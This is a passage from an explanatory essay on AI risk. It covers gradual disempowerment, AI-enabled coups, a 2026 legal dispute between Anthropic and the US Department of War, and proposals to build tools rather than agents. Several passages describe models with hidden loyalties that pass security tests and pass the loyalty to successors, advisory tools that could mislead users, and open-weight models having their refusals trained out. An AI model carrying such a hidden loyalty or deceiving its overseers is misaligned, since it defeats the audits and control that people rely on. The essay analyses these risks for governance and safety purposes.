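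Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. If a government pays an income to everyone who has lost a job, it solves an economic problem, but people who used to fund the government through their taxes now depend on it for their income. If a government regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what the public hears.

Davidson asks why institutions that start in fairly good condition would not keep each other that way. The tobacco example doesn't answer this question, because it shows only that damage can spread, and governments did eventually restrict smoking. A better answer from Kulveit and colleagues is that the incentive to use AI affects all three areas at once, so a government that is automating its own offices is poorly placed to slow automation elsewhere.

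### Two firms

Suppose two wholesalers, Harrow and Dunn, sell spare parts for farm machinery. They use the same AI to set prices and order stock, and at each firm it makes 1,000 decisions a day. Harrow's managers approve every decision. Each approval takes three minutes and costs $3 of a manager's time, or $3,000 a day. The AI gets 2% of its decisions wrong, which is 20 a day, and each mistake costs $100 on average. The managers catch half of the mistakes, so approval saves $1,000 a day.

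Dunn no longer has a manager approve orders. It loses the $1,000 but saves the $3,000, so it is $2,000 a day better off, or about $500,000 over a year of 250 working days. It can use the money to undercut Harrow. It also reacts at once when a supplier changes a price, while Harrow's orders wait for a manager to approve them.

With these costs, approval pays for itself only if the AI is wrong more than 6% of the time, so it becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.5%, the managers would save $250 a day and still cost $3,000. They might start approving decisions in batches without reading them, which would keep some of the cost and lose most of the benefit. Eventually Harrow has to drop approval or lose its customers, even if its owners would prefer to keep people involved. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will face such competition from teams of humans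 and AI assistants before they face it from autonomous agents.

The same calculation favours human review of large decisions. If a mistake would cost $10,000, checking the decision saves $100 on average, so an hour's review at $60 is worthwhile. It would make sense for Dunn's directors to keep approving new warehouses themselves. But the firm counts only its own losses. Neither Harrow nor Dunn bears the loss if nobody in the district learns the trade any more, or if regulators can't find anyone who understands why prices rose.

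Suppose most industries follow Dunn and a government is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on training workers. If the training raises wages by $40 billion and the government taxes wages at 30%, it gets back $12 billion, which is $2 billion more than it spent. Once AI does most of the work, the same training might raise wages by only $10 billion and bring in $3 billion in tax, so power stations for data centres would be a better investment.

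Citizens can still vote for the training, and a government that wants to win elections may provide it. But the government no longer needs skilled workers to fund its budget, and a general strike would barely reduce its revenue. It would therefore risk much less than it would now if it made voting harder or ignored a court. Even ministers who respected the voters might rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what the existing ones mean, so replacing those ministers in an election would change little. How fast this happens depends on how quickly real firms and governments delegate decisions, which the example can't show.

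### Dependence, speed and competition

The example combines three ways of losing control that need different remedies. One is dependence, since the ministers can't overrule the budgeting AI without the health system collapsing. Dependence alone is not disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to change course, and it counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to restore it. The remedy for dependence, in the ministry and elsewhere, is to keep staff who could still do the work without the AI.

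People can also lose control because an AI's decisions are too fast or complex for them to review. They could switch the system off without serious harm, but they don't know when they should. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a precedent, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. In less than half an hour, one very large sell order set off automated selling that erased almost $1 trillion from the value of US shares, and prices then rebounded. Firms had taken years to adopt the trading programs involved.

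Competition is a different problem, because people may understand the system and be able to stop it, but anyone who stops it loses to a rival who doesn't. Harrow needs a rule that also binds Dunn, because training its own managers better can't solve this. After the Flash Crash, US regulators required trading to pause when a share price moved too far too quickly. The rule applied to everyone, so no trader lost business by waiting.

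*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines all three in a single sequence. AI systems first write emails, then supervise departments, and later manage supply chains too large for anyone to follow. People lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Armed forces also come to depend on AI, because one without it would lose to one with it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human approval in battle could shrink to clicking "accept, accept, accept". If necessary, they would stop requiring human approval for every minor engagement, but they would still require it for severe or escalatory attacks.

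Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people could lose control through sensible decisions, without any revolt by machines. They say less about why institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed. They also advise governments to adopt AI quickly, though prudently, in the economy and the armed forces, which would add to the pressure they describe. Their advice makes sense if no country can safely hold back alone. The pressure is strong enough that even people who warn about it recommend competing.

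### The record of earlier automation

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, and over that time ordinary people in many countries gained political power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could have a different effect because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. A calculator still needed someone to decide what to calculate, but AI could make that decision as well as do the arithmetic.

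The historical record is also what their theory would predict, because states needed educated workers throughout the period. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. The past therefore can't show what happens once workers are no longer needed, and neither can rising wages. In their simple model, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do all of them.

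That makes the theory hard to test early, and it relies on AI replacing nearly all human work. If patients keep wanting human nurses, or robots remain clumsy for decades, people would keep some of their bargaining power, though the theory includes no estimate of how much they would need to stay in control.

### Resistance and the 2026 critique

A society losing its jobs and influence would probably protest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback loops that make things worse. Both leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. People who lose work or freedom form movements, others organise against them, and the conflict changes what governments and companies do with the technology.

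Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which AI was an issue. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States differ so much in their institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss of control.

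He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting superhuman AI, possibly before anyone has built it. Fear that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widely believed forecast of superhuman AI could likewise provoke people to act in ways that prevent such AI.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict and mostly assume that automated policing would contain a revolt. But his examples don't show that resistance would work. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The writers had influence because studios needed scripts, and strikers lose that influence once AI can do their jobs. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect resistance early on, while people's work still matters,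 than to expect it to succeed later.

Divergence between countries is a stronger point, because a large bloc that kept people in charge could show others how to do it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such a bloc would fall behind the countries whose people had given up the most control. It might, but being somewhat poorer wouldn't necessarily mean defeat. Much would depend on whether its rivals could use their advantage to coerce it.

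### Property and votes

People would also keep their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains. Davidson adds that if AI systems can't own anything, all the money they make belongs to their owners. Even if they could earn wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that competition might drive those wages down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition also doesn't force owners to give up their firms. Dunn's owners no longer check its decisions, but they still receive its profits and can sell it.

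Kulveit replies that such rights work only as long as other institutions honour them. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Medieval kings had a large say in what its predecessors collected and could spend the money. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, adds that people can survive losing their savings if they can still earn a wage, but may not if they can't. *Gradual Disempowerment* also mentions the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the advantages at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

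One commenter objects that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual process. Power also passed to other people in both the royal and the aristocratic examples. The examples therefore show that a legal title can outlast the power that once came with it, but not that the power would pass to machines, or to nobody.

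### Warnings from aligned AI

If AI systems are aligned, people could ask them where their decisions are leading. Davidson doubts that the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would compete until all of them had lost power. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Truthful AI could warn them and help them negotiate. Because the change would be gradual, people could also learn about it as it happened and respond better than they could now.

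Kulveit answers by asking whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it produces, with no real power. If it serves the president personally, a republic turns into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's instructions. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that they might see it coming and carry on anyway. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains would fall behind. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right.

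An honest AI could warn Harrow and Dunn that dropping approval harms their district, but each would still gain by dropping it. The warning would help most if someone could act on it, as a government could by imposing a rule on both. No authority can impose such a rule on the United States and China, so they would need an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They also propose limiting what AI systems may own, taxing the revenue they generate, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs to follow, the more there is to gain by evading it. They say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control.

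Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who want the truth can still get it, but they become a shrinking minority. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned, but the AI need not seek power. If alignment is solved, he guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He mainly doubts whether the few people at the top would lose control too. He finds it much easier to believe that the same pressures would take power from nearly everyone else.

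## The argument that AGI would give a few people too much power

If an AI system does exactly what it is told, the outcome depends on who gives the orders. The same system would help its owner cure a disease or seize a parliament. Solving alignment would therefore make AI more useful to anyone planning to take power. AI would still be under human control, but a very small group would hold that control.

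### Why rulers have needed other people

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and reluctantly, and citizens and parliamentary staff got in their way. Within about three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon commanded the army, but he needed large numbers of people to carry out an order that many of them thought was wrong.

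Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to hold buildings, officials to process decrees, and workers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. If a plot needs ten commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it, all ten go along only about 11% of the time. Real commanders watch one another, and many will join whichever side seems to be winning, so the true figure could be much higher. But the plotters still have to approach each commander, and each approach could expose the plot.

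With one AI model running all ten units, the plotters would get every unit if the model obeyed and none if it was trained to refuse. If it obeyed, they also wouldn't have to confide in anyone who might report them. Automating an army therefore doesn't necessarily make a coup easier, but it makes the result depend much more on how the model was trained and who can retrain it.

### Three routes to a coup

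Davidson thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely than everyone losing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

One way AGI could concentrate power is by letting a president replace analysts, then officials and finally soldiers with AI systems loyal to the president. Each replacement could have an ordinary justification, such as lower costs or fewer casualties. The president would not need to plan a coup at the start. By the time the president wanted to ignore a court or cancel an election, the people who might have refused to help would already have been replaced.

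Another route is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could train a model that passes every security test and serves its customers well but is secretly loyal to the people who trained it. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that behave normally until they are deployed, then carry out a coup. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to later ones. Such a model would be badly misaligned to everyone except the people it served. It might be harder to catch than a model that became misaligned by accident, because someone who knew the tests would have designed it to pass them.

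The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest models, which leaders of an AI company, or officials working with it, may have before anyone else. If those models were superhuman at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, their users could build up power until nobody could stop them. This route requires a large lead over everyone else's AI, but not an automated army to begin with.

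Every route has obstacles. Armed forces buy equipment slowly, engineers can report what they are asked to build, and courts, journalists and rival agencies could use AI to detect a plot. To strengthen these obstacles, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to set rules against helping with coups, audit models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In the example of the ten units, a plot that needed models from three suppliers, each with an 80% chance of obeying, would succeed about 51% of the time. That is safer than relying on one supplier, but considerably less safe than relying on ten independent people.

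### The intelligence curse

A government or company could also stop depending on people without anyone staging a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison with oil states to anyone who owns AGI. They expect states and companies everywhere to earn their income from AI and to have little financial reason to invest in people.

Kulveit and colleagues use the same comparison, but they argue that the owners of AI may eventually lose control too. Drago and Laine focus on the stage when the owners are still firmly in charge. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate upwards, a process they call pyramid replacement. They also argue that AGI would make existing wealth more powerful. Rich people and governments can't simply buy talent today, because talented people are hard to identify and some would rather work for themselves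 or for a rival. With AGI, money could buy as much skilled work as the available computers could do. People with ability but no capital would lose one of their main ways of challenging those above them.

The comparison with oil is suggestive, but the evidence behind it is mixed. Most published studies find that oil wealth harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions. The comparison may also understate the danger of AGI. Oil states still need soldiers and police, and fear of revolt gives even a rich ruler some reason to spend money on the public. A ruler with automated security forces would have less reason to fear a revolt.

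### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the question of who may set limits on obedient AI reached the American courts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two.

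Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation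 and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. He accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The department's argument is stronger than its language might suggest. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, and a supplier that chose which lawful operations could go ahead would hold power that democracies normally deny to private firms. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the department in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system they rely on.

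However, the law may protect people much less than it used to. In a conversation with Mounk published by Persuasion, Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, explains that the government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone but can often buy personal data from commercial sellers. Analysing that data does not legally count as surveillance. Tracking one ordinary person this way used to cost more than it was worth, because an analyst had to do it. If millions of AI agents replace a few thousand analysts, the cost falls to almost nothing while the law stays the same. The shortage of analysts had protected people's privacy, much as the need for willing soldiers has protected parliaments.

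Yascha Mounk, the political scientist interviewing Ball, doesn't want a government to have technology that lets it watch everyone, or private individuals to control technology that national security depends on. He doubts that this dilemma has a very good answer.

### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the designation was arbitrary. She pointed out that using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, only days before the government called it a threat. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

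On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. While the law in Lin's case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", the law in this case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority applied this to Anthropic because it had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, whether or not the company meant any harm. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to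 stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat.

The majority's reasoning is a problem for Davidson and his co-authors, who want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup. Such a refusal would apply to an illegal act, whereas the department demanded only lawful uses. But in a crisis the government would probably claim that its orders were legal, and a supplier whose model might still refuse them would create the kind of uncertainty that the majority allowed the department to avoid.

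The department had also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude, a fear similar to that of hidden loyalties. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. These points answer the charge against Anthropic but not the wider worry, because a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model before delivery and would need no access afterwards. The government's concession implies that every supplier's model poses this risk.

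The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. The ruling in Washington lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

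Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the department as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. If OpenAI's description is right, the department will accept some limits from a supplier, and the disagreement may be mainly about who interprets them. OpenAI also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. A law would be a sounder basis for limits than either company's contract, because a legislature would set them and the department could not avoid them by changing supplier.

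### Altman's warnings

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned repeatedly that AI could concentrate power in a few hands. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. He promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power and said that AI companies should not make the key decisions alone. In a podcast interview described in TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he said AI could go badly wrong if people ceded control of the future to it and could not recover it, or if one person, company or country became far too powerful.

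TechRadar replies that Altman is already one of the few people who hold this power. In the same interview he said that OpenAI probably had the most users and the best "stack from chips to data centers to models", but also that he wanted everyone else to succeed. *Our principles* acknowledges that OpenAI has become far more influential in recent years. None of this makes the warning false, and someone in his position may understand the danger better than most. But a powerful company's promise to share power is a weak safeguard when the company can change the promise. Altman writes that OpenAI may revise its principles as it learns more, and that it may at times have to give people less power in order to make society more resilient.

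Altman also thinks that fear of AI could concentrate power. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he describes people so worried about AI escaping control that they would trade away a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE takes this as a reference to Amodei, who wants stronger regulation. Altman has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the conflict he describes between liberty and safety is real.

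### A few guarded developers or open release

The other dangers of AGI give governments reasons to restrict it. If only a few well-guarded developers can build or run the strongest systems, terrorists will find it harder to steal one, and inspectors will have fewer places to check for misaligned AI. But those developers, or a government that controls them, would then have exclusive access. Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, because anyone with suitable computers can then run and alter the model. Customers and criminals alike can use it without the company's permission, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

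Under some simple assumptions, a handful of strong, independent AGI developers would be better than either one or a hundred. Suppose every organisation with an AGI has an independent 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, through an accident or by letting the wrong person use it. The yearly risk of at least one disaster is 1% with one organisation, about 3% with three and about 63% with a hundred. The risk of a takeover probably falls fastest when the first few rivals appear, because they could expose or resist a plot. A hundredth organisation would add little to that protection.

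Much depends on the assumptions. Three developers racing each other might each be more careless than one working alone. They might also be less independent than they look, since companies in the same country answer to the same government. The action against Anthropic shows how quickly a government can move against one of them, although employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

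Drago and Laine would rather reduce the need for central control. They propose technical defences that make society harder to attack, so that wide access to AI becomes less dangerous. They also propose stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes ordinary people more productive. These measures would ease the conflict where defence is possible. They would help much less against a weapon that is cheap to make and very hard to stop, so some restriction would still be necessary in that case.

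Limited release is a compromise already in use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would provide its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it gave government partners access. Defenders could then repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. But the company also decided who received that protection first, a small example of the power that makes people worry about exclusive access.

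### How far behind open models are

The power that exclusive access gives depends partly on how soon others catch up. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that Anthropic estimates Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind it, while the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Nearly all the major Chinese companies publish their models' weights, as SiliconANGLE notes, so Anthropic's estimate also gives a rough idea of how far open models trail the best closed ones.

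These figures count against the idea that one company already has a monopoly on capable AI. A firm that tried to exploit its best public model would soon have rivals with similar ones, and within about a year much of the world could download something comparable. But the gap in what people can do is wider. Companies have their newest models before outsiders do, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and exclusive access to those models matters most. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the data centres needed to run a million copies of it. And a lead of a few months could grow much larger if recursive self-improvement began, because the leading company might make several years' worth of progress in that time.

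A small gap also doesn't protect against a leader who replaces soldiers and officials with loyal AI. He needs only a model good enough to do their jobs, not the best in the world. If a supplier refused to sell him a model without restrictions, he could download an open-weight one and train the refusals out of it.

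## The proposal to build powerful tools instead of AGI

Most of the dangers described so far come from AI systems that act on their own or replace the people who used to do the work. Some writers propose building powerful AI tools instead of AGI. These tools would inform people's decisions but leave the decisions to people. The writers argue that such tools would bring most of the benefits of AGI with much less risk.

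### Map directions and AI services

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained the decision in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One reason was that the institute seemed to assume AGI would be an agent, while Karnofsky thought it could be a tool like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that a misleading map would serve.

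Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate that calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, which would let them leave the action out. He put the chance of disaster from a superhuman agent with a carefully designed goal above 90%, even if 100 leading experts had checked the argument that the goal was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. A tool would let people study such a goal before giving it to an agent.

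*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea from one program to an economy of them. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, expected general ability to come from many AI services, each with a limited task. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it delivers the text. It has no goal beyond that point, and so no reason to preserve itself. Drexler thus uses the orthogonality thesis as reassurance, since it implies that even a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that soon ends.

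Some of these services would develop new ones. AI systems could find better algorithms, and developers could use those algorithms to build stable products and test them before release. The industry would then achieve recursive self-improvement without any program that rewrites itself. Drexler's services include some agents with limited tasks, so he doesn't require a person to approve every action. He also expects "ample risks", including criminal uses, addictive applications, and people using the services to build a dangerous AGI.

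### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky within months. He argued that having a person approve a superhuman plan may provide little protection, because she can't judge it. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a search through billions of possible moves. If a tool offers a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may have to take much of the explanation on trust. They could at least test the protein in cells before giving it to anyone, whereas a government couldn't run a similar test on a plan to reorganise its economy.

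To display a plan, the tool also has to select an explanation, and its developers have to specify what makes one explanation better than another. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a man asks how to get rid of his disease as cheaply as possible. A tool scored on the accuracy of its predictions replies that he will soon die. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the tool were instead scored on how well things turn out, a useful lie would score better than the truth.

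Drexler answers part of this objection. He suggests that developers can score advice by what would happen if the client followed it, with no credit for persuading the client. Training then doesn't reward flattery or alarm. Drexler concedes that companies may still prefer systems whose messages appeal to customers. His method removes an incentive for misleading advice, but it doesn't help the client understand the plan, so the client still depends on the tool being right.

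### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed from the start to have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. A chatbot learns partly to imitate what people write and partly to produce answers they like, whereas Scientist AI would learn only to explain and predict. It would also report how uncertain it was.

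To keep an AI system from developing agency by accident, Bengio and colleagues would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on what it causes in the world. They might also restrict it to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under conditions that don't hold. For example, if a regulator asks whether a bank will fail, a published forecast of failure could start a panic that makes the bank fail. The regulator could instead ask how likely failure would be if nobody ever saw the forecast. The system then couldn't improve its score by causing a panic, which addresses the problem in Yudkowsky's example.

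The system's three main uses would be to help scientists with their research, help them design more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail on other companies' agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would do serious harm. If the limit were 1% and the estimate 3%, a simple program would block the action. People would still have to define serious harm and choose the limit. The guardrail would also have to interpret the agent's plan well enough to predict its effects, which becomes harder as agents improve.

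### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

While Bengio and colleagues describe a system to build, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes which systems to avoid. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, meaning it can carry out long tasks with little oversight; high generality, meaning it can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do; and high intelligence, meaning it matches experts at its best tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but narrow and passive, and GPT-4 was general but neither autonomous nor expert.

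If a system lacks one of the three properties, people can limit the damage. A chess program may make moves that nobody foresees, but it will only play chess. A general and brilliant system that can't act has an effect only when someone uses its answer. An autonomous general assistant of modest ability makes mistakes that competent people can catch. A system with all three properties has none of these limits, and it can replace people outright. Aguirre still expects systems with two of the properties to need "major efforts to manage". He compares a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

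Aguirre also accepts that expert-level autonomous AI might be manageable, since society already manages many clever people. He opposes building it largely because he expects that companies would compete to improve it and that it would help improve itself, resulting in superintelligence. He compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't understand what the company was doing or correct it.

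His later essay *Control Inversion* develops this claim, defining meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It concludes that people could not keep such control over a superintelligence, partly because they would be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. The newsletter Import AI quotes Aguirre's view that as AI becomes more autonomous it will "more and more absorb power", whereas tools grant power. A country that built superintelligence first would therefore lose control of it.

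The claim about conflict holds only if the system wants something its owners don't. The robot in the off-switch game accepts correction because it is unsure what the person wants, so conflict isn't inevitable in principle. The comparison with the fern is harder to answer, because even with a well-meaning superintelligence, people would be unable to tell whether it was still doing what they wanted.

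### Limits on computation and liability

Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation that AI systems use. Models could use no more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, which was more than any had used when he wrote in March 2025, and could run at no more than 10²⁰ operations a second. He estimated that OpenAI's o3 model would have needed about that speed to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person, so the second cap would have kept similar systems from thinking much faster than people. Companies would have to report models that used more than 10²⁵ operations in training or ran at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.

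Aguirre chose to regulate computation because it is hard to hide. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Manufacturers could add locks like those that disable a stolen phone, so that a chip would stop running large models unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. The regulator could check where a chip was by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. He proposes that the United States pause the largest training runs and then negotiate an agreement with China and others, overseen by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

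A fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the best general models improved at that rate, regulators would have to lower the training cap from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵ within five years to keep the models from becoming more capable. The lower cap would be roughly half the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Cheaper chips would also bring more and more ordinary computers under the rules. The caps could delay superintelligence, but they probably couldn't prevent it permanently without much more intrusive monitoring.

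The caps alone would not stop AGI, so Aguirre adds rules on liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if they had taken care. Victims could claim from any company involved, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. Regulators would also license systems according to risk, often based on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

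| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on its use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limits on harm, and a shutdown switch nobody can remove |
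| Above either computation cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

These rules ban only systems above a cap. Aguirre expects liability to make companies hold off on building AGI below the cap until they can show it is controllable.

### Pressure to turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that agents would beat tools even if the tools were safe. Gwern partly relies on the economics that led Dunn to drop human approval, but adds that agents would become more intelligent. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that no human game contained. Similarly, a robot arm can't learn to grip from recordings of random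 movements, because hardly any of them end in a grip. It has to try a movement, see what nearly works and try again. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough training it should be able to match any tool.

Gwern applies this to Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. So many drivers follow its directions that the directions change the traffic it predicts, and sending each driver along the fastest route can make everyone slower. Each driver still decides whether to follow the directions, but the program affects traffic across the whole city.

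However, the argument about learning uses a very broad idea of agency. Gwern includes choices inside a program, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to study next, and these require no power over the outside world. AlphaGo could practise against itself for months and then only recommend moves to a human player. Drexler separates how developers train a system from what they let it do afterwards. That agents may learn better does not mean people have to release them.

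It is harder to keep a capable predictor from becoming an agent. A short program can ask a model that only answers questions for the best next step towards a goal, carry out that step, report the result and ask again. The model still only answers questions, but the model and program together are an agent. The essay *Tools want to become agents* points out that the model might recommend this arrangement itself, because if its owner asks for the best plan using everything available, the model may be the most useful resource.

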